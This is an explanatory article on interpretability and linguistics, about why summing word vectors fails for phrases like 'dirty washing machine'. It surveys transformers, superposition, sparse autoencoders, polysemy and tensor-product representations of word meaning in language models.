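# When adding word meanings fails: how language models represent words whose meaning depends on context

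## The washing-machine problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Language models represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a long line of research treats the meaning of a phrase as the sum of its words' vectors. This often works. Suppose that adding the vector for "wash" turns "dirty" into "clean". Adding it to "dirty shirt" should then give something close to "clean shirt", which matches what washing does to a shirt. But addition fails for "dirty washing machine". The phrase contains "dirty" and a form of "wash", so the sum is something like "clean machine". The machine is still dirty, because "washing" here describes what the machine is for.

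A model cannot solve the problem by ignoring "wash" whenever "machine" is nearby, because people do wash washing machines. After "She washed the dirty washing machine," the model should represent the machine as clean. It has to infer that change from "washed" and not from "washing."

Additive composition means representing a phrase by the sum of the vectors of its words or features. A collision is a case where that sum gives the wrong meaning because a word means something else in that context. The washing machine is a made-up example of a collision. No published experiment seems to have used the phrase, so the evidence has to come from other words. The problem is general, however. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, 2023) describes a "natural tension between compositionality and contextuality". Words need fairly stable meanings for people to build new phrases out of them, but what a word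 contributes also depends on its neighbours.

### Word vectors and what it means to add them

A word vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that places a word at a point in a space with that many dimensions. A model learns these numbers from text. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) used the Skip-gram model, a small neural network trained only to predict which words appear near a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. To add two vectors, one adds their first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on. One then looks for the word or phrase whose vector is nearest to the sum.

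Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector closer to "Paris" than to any other word. "German" plus "airlines" gives a vector near "Lufthansa". For "Russian" plus "river", the nearest entry is "Moscow" and the second nearest is "Volga River". Mikolov and colleagues explain that these sums work because a word's vector encodes, on a logarithmic scale, how probable each other word is nearby. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum favours words likely to appear near both, and addition behaves roughly like a logical AND.

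On that explanation, the sum of "dirty", "washing" and "machine" picks out words likely to appear near all three, but it does not record which word modifies which. Mikolov and colleagues identify two inherent limits of such vectors: they ignore word order, and they cannot represent idiomatic phrases. "Air Canada", for example, is not a natural combination of "air" and "Canada", and "Boston Globe" is the name of a newspaper. To handle such phrases, they found pairs of words that occur together much more often than their separate counts would suggest, and gave each pair its own vector.

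Vectors of this kind are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. All the word's meanings therefore share one vector, a defect that the survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) calls meaning conflation.

### What a transformer does to a word's vector

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that start from static vectors and then change them. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. After any layer, the stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

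Two types of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads, and a head works in three steps:

- It computes a weight for each pair of positions, using the vectors at both.
- It takes a weighted average of transformed vectors from the source positions.
- It transforms the average once more and adds it to the stream at the destination.

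A head at "machine" can therefore fetch information from "washing" and from "dirty". An MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers call it a "feed-forward layer") uses only the vector at one position. It passes that vector through a layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back to the stream. The layer also applies a nonlinear function, which is important for collisions because it allows a neuron to respond when the vector contains traces of both "washing" and "machine" but stay inactive when it contains only one of them.

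Transformers rely heavily on addition, but this does not by itself make them especially prone to the washing-machine error. Additive composition sums one fixed vector per word, whereas the residual stream sums contributions that the layers compute from the context, and these can be negative. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a layer deletes it, and they report hints that certain neurons and heads delete information by reading it in and writing out its opposite. A transformer therefore has the means to cancel an unwanted "cleaned", but whether it does so in such cases has to be tested.

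There is also a constraint of order. Most current models read from left to right, and each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, illustrate this with the Space Needle in Seattle. At "Space", the model cannot yet add anything about Seattle, since the next word might as well be "Jam" or "Station". They allow for exceptions where the beginning gives the ending away, as "The Eiff" does. By the same reasoning, the vector at "washing" cannot change in the light of a "machine" that comes after it. Any correction has to happen at "machine" or later, and a researcher who looks for it at "washing" is looking in the wrong place. (BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, is free of this limit.)

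### Features, and a tool for finding them

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as a text being in French or someone having cleaned something. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, the intermediate vectors it computes, and an activation is the weighted sum of the directions of the features present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes this sum as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is active. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this a "bag of features". A bag containing "dirty", "washing" and "machine" doesn't record what is dirty or what does the washing. The paper raises the possibility that models hold more structure than this, as most computer programs do.

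The hypothesis does not predict the washing-machine error. Elhage and colleagues stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from features to activations is linear, and that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. A model could therefore satisfy the hypothesis and still have a feature for "appliance that washes things" that activates for the whole phrase, while the feature for "someone has cleaned this" stays off. They also concede that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with a collision, since a defender can always propose another feature.

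A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, so limited room is not an obvious objection to proposing more features. It does this through superposition, which gives features directions that are nearly perpendicular. This causes some interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. It is unsettled how many features a model can store this way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) tries to answer the question mathematically, arguing that existing theory gives no clear bounds.

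A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, give the formula:

x ≈ x₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation, x₀ is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and each fᵢ(x) is a strength that is zero or positive. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing x and the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given input. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Minegishi and colleagues used 32 times as many by default. Each learned direction is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature that the language model uses.

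An SAE of this standard kind can only add up the contributions of its latents, and Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, show that this leaves it two flawed ways to represent a word like "Starbucks". It can use one latent for the name, which hides any relation to the name's parts, or it can combine a "star" latent with a "coffee" latent, which makes the company indistinguishable from a text that happens to mention both. Their alternative adds products of latents to the sum, so that what one latent contributes depends on which others are active. The same problem applies to "washing machine". If a standard SAE has a separate latent for the phrase, the reason may be the SAE's format rather than how the model represents the phrase.

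This matters in practice because researchers label latents, train probes (small classifiers that read a property off the activations) and edit directions to change a model's behaviour. If the direction they call "cleaning" actually tracks the word form "wash", the probe will detect cleaning at every mention of a washing machine, and the edit will affect how the model represents appliances as well as the act of cleaning. A monitor for deception could similarly respond to the word "deception" and miss actual cases of it.

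### Polysemy, homonymy and polysemantic neurons

A word's meaning can depend on context in quite different ways. In homonymy, one word form has several unrelated meanings. Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, a survey of the linguistic, psychological and computational evidence, give "match", "bat" and "mole" as examples. In polysemy, the meanings are distinct but related: "school" can refer to a building with a brown facade, an administration that bans certain shoes, or a team that wins the play-offs. Polysemy is far more common. They cite one estimate that 40% of frequent English words are polysemous, while about 4% of words are homonymous. Some scholars think that practically every content word is polysemous to some degree. The boundary between homonymy and polysemy is blurred because relatedness is partly a matter of judgement.

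Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Word Senses and WordNet*, use "polysemy" more broadly, for any ambiguity between senses, related or not. The narrower use, which covers only related senses, is more helpful for the washing machine, which is plainly not a case of homonymy. "Washing" names the same activity in "washing a shirt" and "washing machine", but the two uses differ in whether anyone has carried it out. The textbook's criteria for separate senses include independent truth conditions and different grammatical behaviour, and "washing" arguably meets both. A washed machine is one that somebody has washed, while a washing machine may never have been used. The same pattern appears in "frying pan", "sewing machine" and "sleeping bag". Linguists call polysemy regular when another word's senses differ in exactly the same way, so this looks like a regular case. If so, a model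 may not need a special entry for "washing", because it could use a general pattern for words that name a purpose.

Minegishi and colleagues use "polysemous" for words and "polysemantic" for neurons and other parts of a model's activations that respond to several unrelated things. A neuron can be polysemantic even if every word it responds to has a single meaning. Conversely, a neuron or latent can track a single word but be sense-blind, meaning that it doesn't distinguish the word's meanings. For example, it might respond about equally to "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between her teeth".

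### The rival accounts

One possible explanation of how a model gets "dirty washing machine" right is context-dependent rewriting, in which layers change a word's vector according to the words around it. The model starts with the same embedding for "washing" in every sentence. Over several layers, it adds the idea of a purpose to the vector at "machine", and either never adds "cleaned" or cancels it. The model needs no list of senses, and each context might produce a slightly different vector.

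The other account relies on sense-specific features, each active for one meaning of a word and inactive for its other meanings. One direction would stand for washing as something done to an object and another for washing as a purpose. Addition then works again, because the model adds the direction for the intended meaning. The idea comes from an older remedy for static vectors. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* describes this remedy, which gives each sense its own vector and takes the senses either from a dictionary-like resource or from patterns in the contexts where the word occurs. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) framed the choice between the accounts as whether a model has endlessly many context-specific vectors for a word or in effect picks from a finite set of senses.

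Linguists have long had a similar dispute about whether the human mind lists every sense of a word separately or derives them all from one representation. Haber and Poesio compare both views and find growing support for hybrids.

A third possibility is that the model stores "washing machine" as one unit. Mikolov and colleagues did this deliberately for their phrases. Feucht and colleagues propose that language models develop something like it in training, an "implicit vocabulary" that includes names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg". At "machine", the model would retrieve a vector for the appliance, "dirty" would add to it as usual, and "washing" would no longer be a separate term in the sum. This is quite plausible for such a common phrase, but it helps less with a carrot-washing machine, which few texts mention. The meaning of "washing machine" is also easier to work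 out from its words than that of "break a leg", and whatever the model stores would have to preserve the link to washing for the model to answer what the machine does.

These accounts can be combined, since rewriting is a process that might produce a sense-specific feature. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism that combines them for single words that the model receives in pieces, such as "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention first gathers information from the earlier pieces at the last one. MLP layers then retrieve a stored vector for the whole word and add it to the residual stream, where it gradually becomes dominant. A two-word phrase might work the same way. Attention would carry information about "washing" forward to "machine", and an MLP layer that responds to the pair would activate a feature for the purpose or for the appliance.

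Some findings that look decisive would therefore settle little. A word's vector can change with context even if the model has sense-specific features, and finding such a feature doesn't rule out rewriting, since rewriting may have turned the feature on. The remaining, narrower dispute is whether the changes draw on a limited set of directions that the model reuses across contexts, or whether nearly every context gets its own direction.

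## What the algebra of addition allows and forbids

An example with invented numbers shows where addition fails. Suppose a model represents cleanliness along one direction, the unit vector u. A word's cleanliness score is its vector's component along u. "Clean" scores +1, "dirty" scores −1, and "wash" scores +2, the change needed to go from dirty to clean. "Shirt" and "machine" score 0. For simplicity, "washing" and "washed" have the same vector as "wash".

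| What the text describes | Sum of scores | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| a dirty shirt | −1 | −1 |
| a dirty shirt that someone washes | +1 | +1 |
| a dirty washing machine | +1 | −1 |
| a dirty washing machine that someone washes | +3 | +1 |
| a clean shirt that someone washes | +3 | +1 |

Addition gives the dirty washing machine a score of +1, which means "clean", before anyone has washed it. Washing it then raises the score to +3, which corresponds to nothing.

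Vectors learned from real text would probably spread the error across both examples. According to one theorem, a static vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted average of the vectors for its senses. If half the occurrences of "washing" came before "machine", its score would be about +1 instead of +2. The dirty shirt would then end up at 0 after a wash, and the dirty washing machine would start at 0, so both scores would be wrong.

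There are two obvious repairs, one for each of the rival accounts. The first gives "washing" a second vector for its use as a purpose, with a score of 0. The phrase then sums to −1, and a real wash takes it to +1. The second repair keeps one vector and adds a rule that zeroes the cleanliness component of "washing" when "machine" follows. (In a model that reads left to right, a layer would have to apply this rule at "machine", by adding −2u there.)

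We can write the vector for "washing" as 2u + q, where q is everything else about washing, such as water and soap. The first repair looks up q, and the second computes 2u + q − 2u, which is also q. Both repairs therefore give the phrase the same vector, so no probe, similarity score or sparse autoencoder applied only to that vector can distinguish them. Earlier layers might help, but finding a u coefficient of +2 early and 0 later would fit both accounts, because on either one the embedding of "washing" is the same in every sentence.

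### Washing sets a value

The last row of the table is a different problem. The shirt is already clean, "wash" has its ordinary sense, and the sum is still wrong. Neither repair helps, because a fixed shift is the wrong operation. Washing brings a shirt to clean from wherever it started. The operation that does this removes whatever component the vector has along u and then adds +1:

x → x − (x·u)u + u

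Here x·u is the current score. A dirty shirt goes from −1 to 0 to +1, and a clean one goes from +1 to 0 to +1. Everything else about the shirt stays the same, and washing it twice has the same effect as washing it once. If "dirty" similarly sets the score to −1, then order matters too, whereas adding −1 and +2 gives the same total in either order. A shirt washed and then dirtied ends at −1, while one dirtied and then washed ends at +1.

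The new operation is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* describes maps of this form, t₁ ≈ At₂ + b, as a generalisation of vector differences, which are the special case where A is the identity matrix. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that affine maps, and even plain matrices, closely approximate how models get from one word to a related one, such as an inflected form, although the models' own computation is highly nonlinear. This is weak evidence about washing, because inflecting a word is not a change of state.

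There is another way to see why no fixed shift will do. Let s be the score beforehand, and let h be 1 if someone washes the object and 0 otherwise. The score afterwards is

s + h − hs

The last term is a product, so the effect of washing depends on the object's initial state, which statisticians call an interaction. Across the four combinations (clean or dirty, washed or not), the initial state, washing and their interaction each account for a third of the variation in the final score. With pure addition, the interaction would be zero.

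*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) applies the same split to activations in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama3.2, using sets of four conditions that cover every combination of two properties. For entity binding, which means keeping track of what belongs to what, the interaction's share was between 9% and 22% at a shallow layer and between 49% and 82% at a middle one. For syntax, it stayed below 10% at every depth sampled. If washing resembles binding, addition should describe a model's early layers fairly well and its middle layers badly.

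### The limit on linear readouts

A readout is anything that extracts a number from a vector, such as a probe. A linear readout multiplies each entry of the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: p·x + b. Applied to a phrase whose vector is the sum of its words' vectors, it gives

p·(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) + b = p·v₁ + p·v₂ + … + p·vₙ + b

Removing word k from the phrase changes the readout by p·vₖ, which doesn't depend on the other words. So with summed word vectors and a linear readout, a word contributes the same amount in every phrase. "Washing" can't contribute +2 when someone washes a shirt and 0 in "washing machine". Better vectors or more dimensions won't help, because the proof holds for any word vectors.

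One might object that the exact score doesn't matter as long as its sign is right. This does leave some room. If "machine" scored −3, "dirty washing machine" would come out at −2, which correctly counts as dirty. But "clean machine" would come out at −2 as well, so somebody would have to adjust "clean" too, and so on. In some cases no adjustment works. Cold beer and warm soup are good, while warm beer and cold soup are bad. Under addition,

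r(cold beer) + r(warm soup) = r(warm beer) + r(cold soup)

because both sides contain the same four words. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of vectors and weights gets all four signs right.

When a linear readout fails inside a language model, however, the researcher may have looked for the wrong property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an example from OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Similarly, a probe for "clean" might do badly in a model that has a linear feature for "someone has cleaned this".

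A model could also have features for pairs of words, such as one that is active only for "washing" with "machine". The proof would not apply to this model, because its representation would no longer be a sum of one vector per word. But these features help only with pairs the model has learned. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) develops the theory for kernel models, which include linear readouts of fixed features. With features for combinations, such models can solve tasks whose answers are sums over combinations. However, they generalise to unseen combinations only if the answer is a sum over the individual components, which is not true for a collision.

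The same rigidity makes addition useful. Ten adjectives and ten nouns make a hundred phrases, but if each phrase is the sum of its words, there are only twenty vectors to learn. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that with perfectly additive features, two combinations for each value of a concept are enough to get all the unseen ones right. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) shows the converse for concepts with two values and linear readouts trained in the standard way. In that setting, additive structure with perpendicular directions is necessary as well as sufficient for getting unseen combinations right. Both papers are about images and concern concepts that can vary independently. Still, they suggest that training should push models towards addition, and towards something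 else only where words change each other's meanings.

### Sums that differ and sums that are identical

In the washing-machine error, the sum is misleading but the information is still there. A nonlinear neuron that responds only to "washing" and "machine" together can use it. Let a be 1 if "washing" is present, let m be 1 if "machine" is present, and let the neuron compute

max(0, a + m − 1)

If its output adds −2u to the vector, the dirty washing machine goes back to −1.

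"A dirty machine washed dishes" and "a machine washed dirty dishes" contain the same five words, so their sums are identical. Any function of the sum, however nonlinear, must give the same output for both sentences, so it cannot recover whether the machine or the dishes were dirty.

The washing machine example can fail in this way too. "The dirty washing machine" and "washing the dirty machine" consist of the same four words, and the neuron above responds to both. It would therefore cancel the activity sense of "washing" even in the second phrase, where something is being washed. A correction that works in general must depend on how the words are arranged as well as which words are present.

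Researchers who built phrase vectors before transformers knew this problem well. Grefenstette (2013), in *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, points out that addition gives "John drank wine" and "Wine drank John" the same vector, and that it jumbles word meanings more as sentences get longer. One response was to weight each word by its position, which separates the two sentences but captures word order rather than grammar. "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" should get similar vectors, but there is no reason to expect position weights to produce them.

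Another response was to multiply the vectors entry by entry, which did better than addition in tests on ambiguous verbs. But multiplication also ignores word order, and a zero in any word's vector makes that entry zero for the whole phrase. In the cleanliness example, "shirt" scores 0, so "dirty shirt" would also score 0.

A transformer is less prone to this problem because it keeps a separate vector for each token and has information about word order. The problem can still arise when it combines several words into one vector, as it must for the vector at "machine" to represent the whole phrase "dirty washing machine".

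### Why addition works as often as it does

Given all this, it is perhaps surprising that adding word vectors works at all. The explanation from Mikolov and colleagues, that adding vectors multiplies probabilities, rests on how the Skip-gram model makes its predictions. Each word has one vector, v, for when it does the predicting and another, v′, for when it is the word predicted. The probability of finding word c near word a is proportional to exp(v′_c·v_a). If one puts in the sum of two words' vectors instead, then

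exp(v′_c·(v_a + v_b)) = exp(v′_c·v_a) × exp(v′_c·v_b)

The right-hand side is proportional to the probability of c near a times its probability near b. Suppose, with invented figures, that "detergent" has probability 0.01 near "washing" and 0.002 near "machine", while "gun" has 0.00001 and 0.01. The products are 0.00002 and 0.0000001, so the sum favours "detergent" by 200 to 1, although "gun" is more likely near "machine" alone. This is why addition is compared to a logical AND. But the AND applies to topics, so a sum could be close to the right appliance and still misrepresent its cleanliness.

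The AND argument also leaves out the gap between a phrase and the sum of its words. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives this gap using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with what chance would predict. The PMI vector of a word that paraphrases a phrase equals the sum of the PMI vectors of the phrase's words, plus two errors. One depends on how good the paraphrase is. The other, the dependence error, disappears only if the phrase's words occur independently of each other, both in general and near each context word.

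"Washing" and "machine" are far from independent. The same is true of the word pairs that Mikolov and colleagues represented with a single vector each, so the argument for addition is weakest for those phrases.

A general tendency for two words to occur together is fairly harmless, because it shifts every entry of the PMI vector by the same amount. The sum becomes inaccurate when context words change that tendency. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) describes an earlier result by Paperno and Baroni in which the sum needs a correction for this change. For example, "laundry" makes it more likely that "washing" and "machine" form a phrase, and "factory" presumably makes it less likely.

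*Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the assumptions behind such theories do not hold for real word vectors. To correct for this, the paper centres the vectors using an average weighted by word frequency. This made the AND operation 3.5 times as accurate, with a result counted as correct if the right word was among the top 100. The paper also gives linear formulas for OR and NOT. NOT is roughly what "dirty washing machine" requires (dirty, and not cleaned), but something has to work out from the context that NOT applies.

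### Composition and superposition

A model could give up addition for the awkward cases and store those combinations separately. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, illustrates how the number of neurons needed depends on the code, using coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a local code has one neuron for each coloured shape, 16 in all. A compositional code has one for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all. A dense code numbers the 16 objects in binary and needs only four neurons.

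Olah argues that the last two codes, the compositional and the dense, use unrelated strategies, so the codes don't form a single scale from one neuron per object to many. The compositional code describes an object by combining features that mean the same thing everywhere. The dense code uses superposition, packing 16 unrelated items into few neurons, so a neuron's activity means little by itself.

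With the local code, a linear readout can select black circles and white triangles while leaving out black triangles and white circles. It can't do this with the compositional code, for the same reason that it can't sort out the beer and the soup. Sense-specific features are a small step towards the local code. A model with separate features for washing as an act and washing as a purpose stores two combinations of word and context as separate items, so a linear readout can treat them differently.

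Composition and superposition also trade off against each other, because a group of m on-off neurons has only 2^m possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n states, so n can't exceed m. If no two features occur together, the same neurons can represent up to 2^m of them, though retrieving one takes a nonlinear step. Olah adds that the two strategies work well together when few features are active at a time and many are mutually exclusive. The senses of a word seem to fit this description, since a word like "washing" rarely has two meanings at once. Storing them separately should therefore take little extra capacity.

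The note also warns that a linear probe can detect a property even when the code has no feature for it. On the local code, a linear probe for "red" works perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. In the same way, a probe could find a general "washing" direction in a model that has only sense-specific features.

### Ways to record what goes with what

None of this solves the dirty dishes problem, where the model has to record which thing is dirty. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* surveys mechanisms that could record this, most of which use matrices, tensors or references between tokens.

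The matrix method represents an ordered pair as Ax + By, with a different matrix for each slot. If A marks properties of the washer and B marks properties of the thing washed, then "dirty" becomes A·dirty when it describes the washer and B·dirty when it describes the thing washed, so the sums differ. To check whether the washer is dirty, the model compares the sum with A·dirty. This works as long as the matrices map features to nearly perpendicular directions, though every extra slot adds some noise. Each matrix is large, with n² entries for vectors of n numbers, but it works for any word, so new phrases need no extra parameters. Attention does something loosely similar, since a head transforms what it copies, but each head can carry only part of a vector and nothing guarantees that different heads write in different directions.

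This mechanism can make the rival accounts harder to tell apart. If a model has m features and uses them in two slots, a sparse autoencoder will tend to find 2m directions, one for each feature v and one for its transformed copy Av. The survey calls the copies echo features. For example, if a head copies information from each token to the next, the feature for "washing" appears at "machine" as its echo. A researcher who found one latent for "she is washing" and another for "washing machine" might conclude that the model represents two senses of "washing", when it has one feature in two slots. The survey suggests checking whether a single matrix maps many such latents onto their partners. There is no reason to expect two real senses of one word to fit a matrix that also pairs up latents for unrelated words.

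Echoes could also interfere with attempts to edit a model, since subtracting a vector v leaves its echo Av in place. All of this was conjecture when the survey appeared.

Slots do not resolve every collision. In "sleeping child" and "sleeping bag", "sleeping" fills the same slot, but only the child is asleep. If the slot's matrix is A, "sleeping" contributes p·(A·sleeping) to a linear readout in both phrases, so the earlier proof applies within the slot. The sum lacks a way for the noun to change what the adjective contributes.

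Grefenstette describes several older models in which a word's contribution can depend on the word it combines with. Baroni and Zamparelli made each adjective a matrix that acts on the noun's vector. The matrix for "sleeping" could then produce "asleep" only to the extent that the noun is an animal or a person. With vectors of 300 numbers, each adjective needs 90,000 numbers instead of 300. These have to be estimated from examples of that adjective, so the method extends to new nouns but not to new adjectives.

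The structured vector space model comes close to context-dependent rewriting. It stores expectations about each word's neighbours, and combining two words filters each one's vector through the other's expectations. Grefenstette objects that the model can't handle "the new red car", because an expectation disappears once used, and that it never produces a single vector for a phrase. The second objection would apply to transformers, which also keep one updated vector per word.

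Tensor methods go further and store the product of every entry of x with every entry of y in a table, xyᵀ. A linear readout of this table can give any weight to any pair of features, so "washing" can count for +2 with one neighbour and 0 with another. But the tables are large. With 2,000 numbers per word, a two-word phrase needs four million entries and a three-word phrase needs eight billion, and phrases of different lengths can't be compared directly. Compressing the table makes it usable but leaves up to m² possible features, one for each pair. Many pairs will be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find. The survey's example is "inspiring architecture", and "carrot-washing" must be rarer still. The survey uses the term "dark matter" for features that standard methods can't reach.

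The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more compact version, which multiplies each word by a role such as "subject" instead of by another word. For a given role, this amounts to applying a matrix to the word, so it is a form of the matrix method in which the matrices share parts. It should therefore handle the dirty dishes example, but not the sleeping bag example without further help.

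*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) shows that the sharing can reduce the number of parameters a probe needs. In OthelloGPT, separate linear probes for the three possible states of each of 64 squares use 98,304 parameters in total. A probe that combines vectors for squares with vectors for states uses 56,582 and also reaches 99% accuracy. The linear probes' directions can be recovered from this probe, which suggests that seemingly separate directions may be views of one underlying structure.

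Similarly, Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built sparse autoencoders directly from role vectors and word vectors, with one latent for each pairing. These autoencoders reconstructed sentence representations nearly as well as trained ones. So we would expect separate latents for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" even if the model has a single representation of "actor".

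With references, the model gives the tokens that belong together a matching tag, or stores the position of one token with the other, instead of combining their vectors. The matrix that reads the tags can be small, there is no separate feature for each pair, and the model can link any words, including ones that have never occurred together. But a tag has no meaning of its own and may be different in every sentence, so a search for meaningful features would probably miss it.

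The best evidence that language models use some structure of this kind comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They took the representations that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, computes for an input and replaced them with ones built from a formula that multiplies each word by its role and adds up the products. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. A formula that gave every word the same role, which amounts to plain addition, did worse on all six.

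The researchers could also move "polite" from the object to the subject by subtracting one word-role product and adding another. The model then nearly always behaved as if it had been given the new sentence (98% of the time for adjectives). On every task except arithmetic, the formula also worked for word-role pairings that had been left out when fitting it. This would be hard to explain if the model stored each pairing as a separate item.

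McCoy and colleagues note that their method can't identify which of several related mechanisms a model uses. A bigger limitation for collisions is that their formula gives each word one vector, whatever its neighbours. The experiment is good evidence that models can keep track of who is polite, but "polite" means the same thing before "economists" as before "tourists". The experiment did not include words like "washing", whose contribution has to change with the noun.

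## Tests on fixed word vectors and on models with built-in senses

Before transformers, most models gave each word a single vector, which seemed a serious defect for words with several meanings. Some researchers trained a separate vector for each sense. Others asked whether the single vector already contained the senses in a form that a calculation could recover.

### One vector as a mixture of senses

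Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, took the second approach. They start from a thought experiment. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Imagine that somebody goes through a large collection of text and replaces every "tie" with "tie1" or "tie2", depending on the meaning. This person then trains vectors for the two new words while keeping all other vectors fixed. According to their theorem, the original vector is roughly a weighted sum of the new ones:

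v(tie) ≈ α v(tie1) + β v(tie2)

Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that meaning. If "tie" refers to clothing in three quarters of its occurrences, α is 0.75 and β is 0.25.

The proof assumes that each stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector c, and that word w appears with a probability roughly proportional to exp(c·v(w)). Under these assumptions, one can get a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and then applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. For "tie", the average weights clothing passages and sports passages by how many there are of each. The linear transformation preserves these weights, so the vector for "tie" combines the two sense vectors with the same weights.

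Relabelling a whole corpus by hand would be laborious, so Arora and colleagues tested the theorem by creating ambiguous words instead. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words with one made-up word, and trained vectors for the made-up words. With ten pairs, the trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

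Recovering the senses from the mixture is harder, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum. Arora and colleagues got around this by splitting all the words' vectors at once. They used sparse coding, a forerunner of sparse autoencoders, to write every word's vector as approximately a sum of a few shared directions. About 2,000 directions worked best, with at most five per word. Since there are far fewer directions than words, many words have to share each one. "Tie" shares one with "trousers" and "blouse", and another with "goalless" and "equaliser". (It also gets one for opera singers. Mistakes like this are common in the last direction or two.)

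Arora and colleagues devised a "police lineup" test to see how good the recovered senses were. The method receives an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and has to pick out the real ones. When it chose four candidates, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the real senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well.

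However, the directions represent topics, and Arora and colleagues concede that 2,000 of them are too coarse to match dictionary senses. The method would probably give "washing" the same direction whether it means an act or a purpose, because both uses appear in texts about laundry and detergent.

To represent a word in a particular sentence, the method weights the word's directions by how well each fits the surrounding words:

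u = Σ p(a | context, word) v(a)

Here v(a) is the vector for direction a, and p is the estimated probability that a is the one in use. The vectors in this sum are fixed, and only the weights depend on context.

Transformers superseded this part of the work because their layers separate a word's senses themselves. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT, using one set of directions for all 12 layers so that they could follow a direction through the model. At the input, one of these directions was equally active for "left" as a verb ("he left the room") and for its other uses. By layer 2 it was more active for the verb, and by layer 4 it separated the two almost perfectly. A classifier using only this direction identified the verb slightly better than a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (F1 scores of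 96.5 and 96.3).

This result fits both accounts, because the layers rewrote the vector and produced a sense-specific direction. "Left" is also an easy case, because the verb and the side differ in grammar and topic, while the uses of "washing" share a topic.

### Does adding a neighbour pick out the right sense?

If a single vector contains all of a word's senses, adding the vectors of its neighbours might be enough to bring out the right one. Kober, Weeds and colleagues tested this in *One Representation per Word* (2017) by comparing word2vec, which has one vector per word, with SENSEMBED, which has one per sense. SENSEMBED's developers used software to label the sense of each word in a corpus, then trained vectors on the labelled text.

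In the first test, the models had to judge how similar two phrases are, such as "buy land" and "leave house". Adding the word2vec vectors gave a correlation of 0.46 with human ratings. SENSEMBED also requires choosing which senses to add, and none of the strategies that Kober and colleagues tried got above 0.39. The usual strategy is to choose the senses that make the two phrases most similar, which exaggerates their similarity. It gave "wave hand" and "leave company" a similarity of 0.42, against a rescaled human rating of 0.20. When Kober and colleagues chose the senses by hand, the similarity fell to 0.08. The low scores therefore don't show that sense vectors are bad, since they may reflect how hard it is to choose senses automatically.

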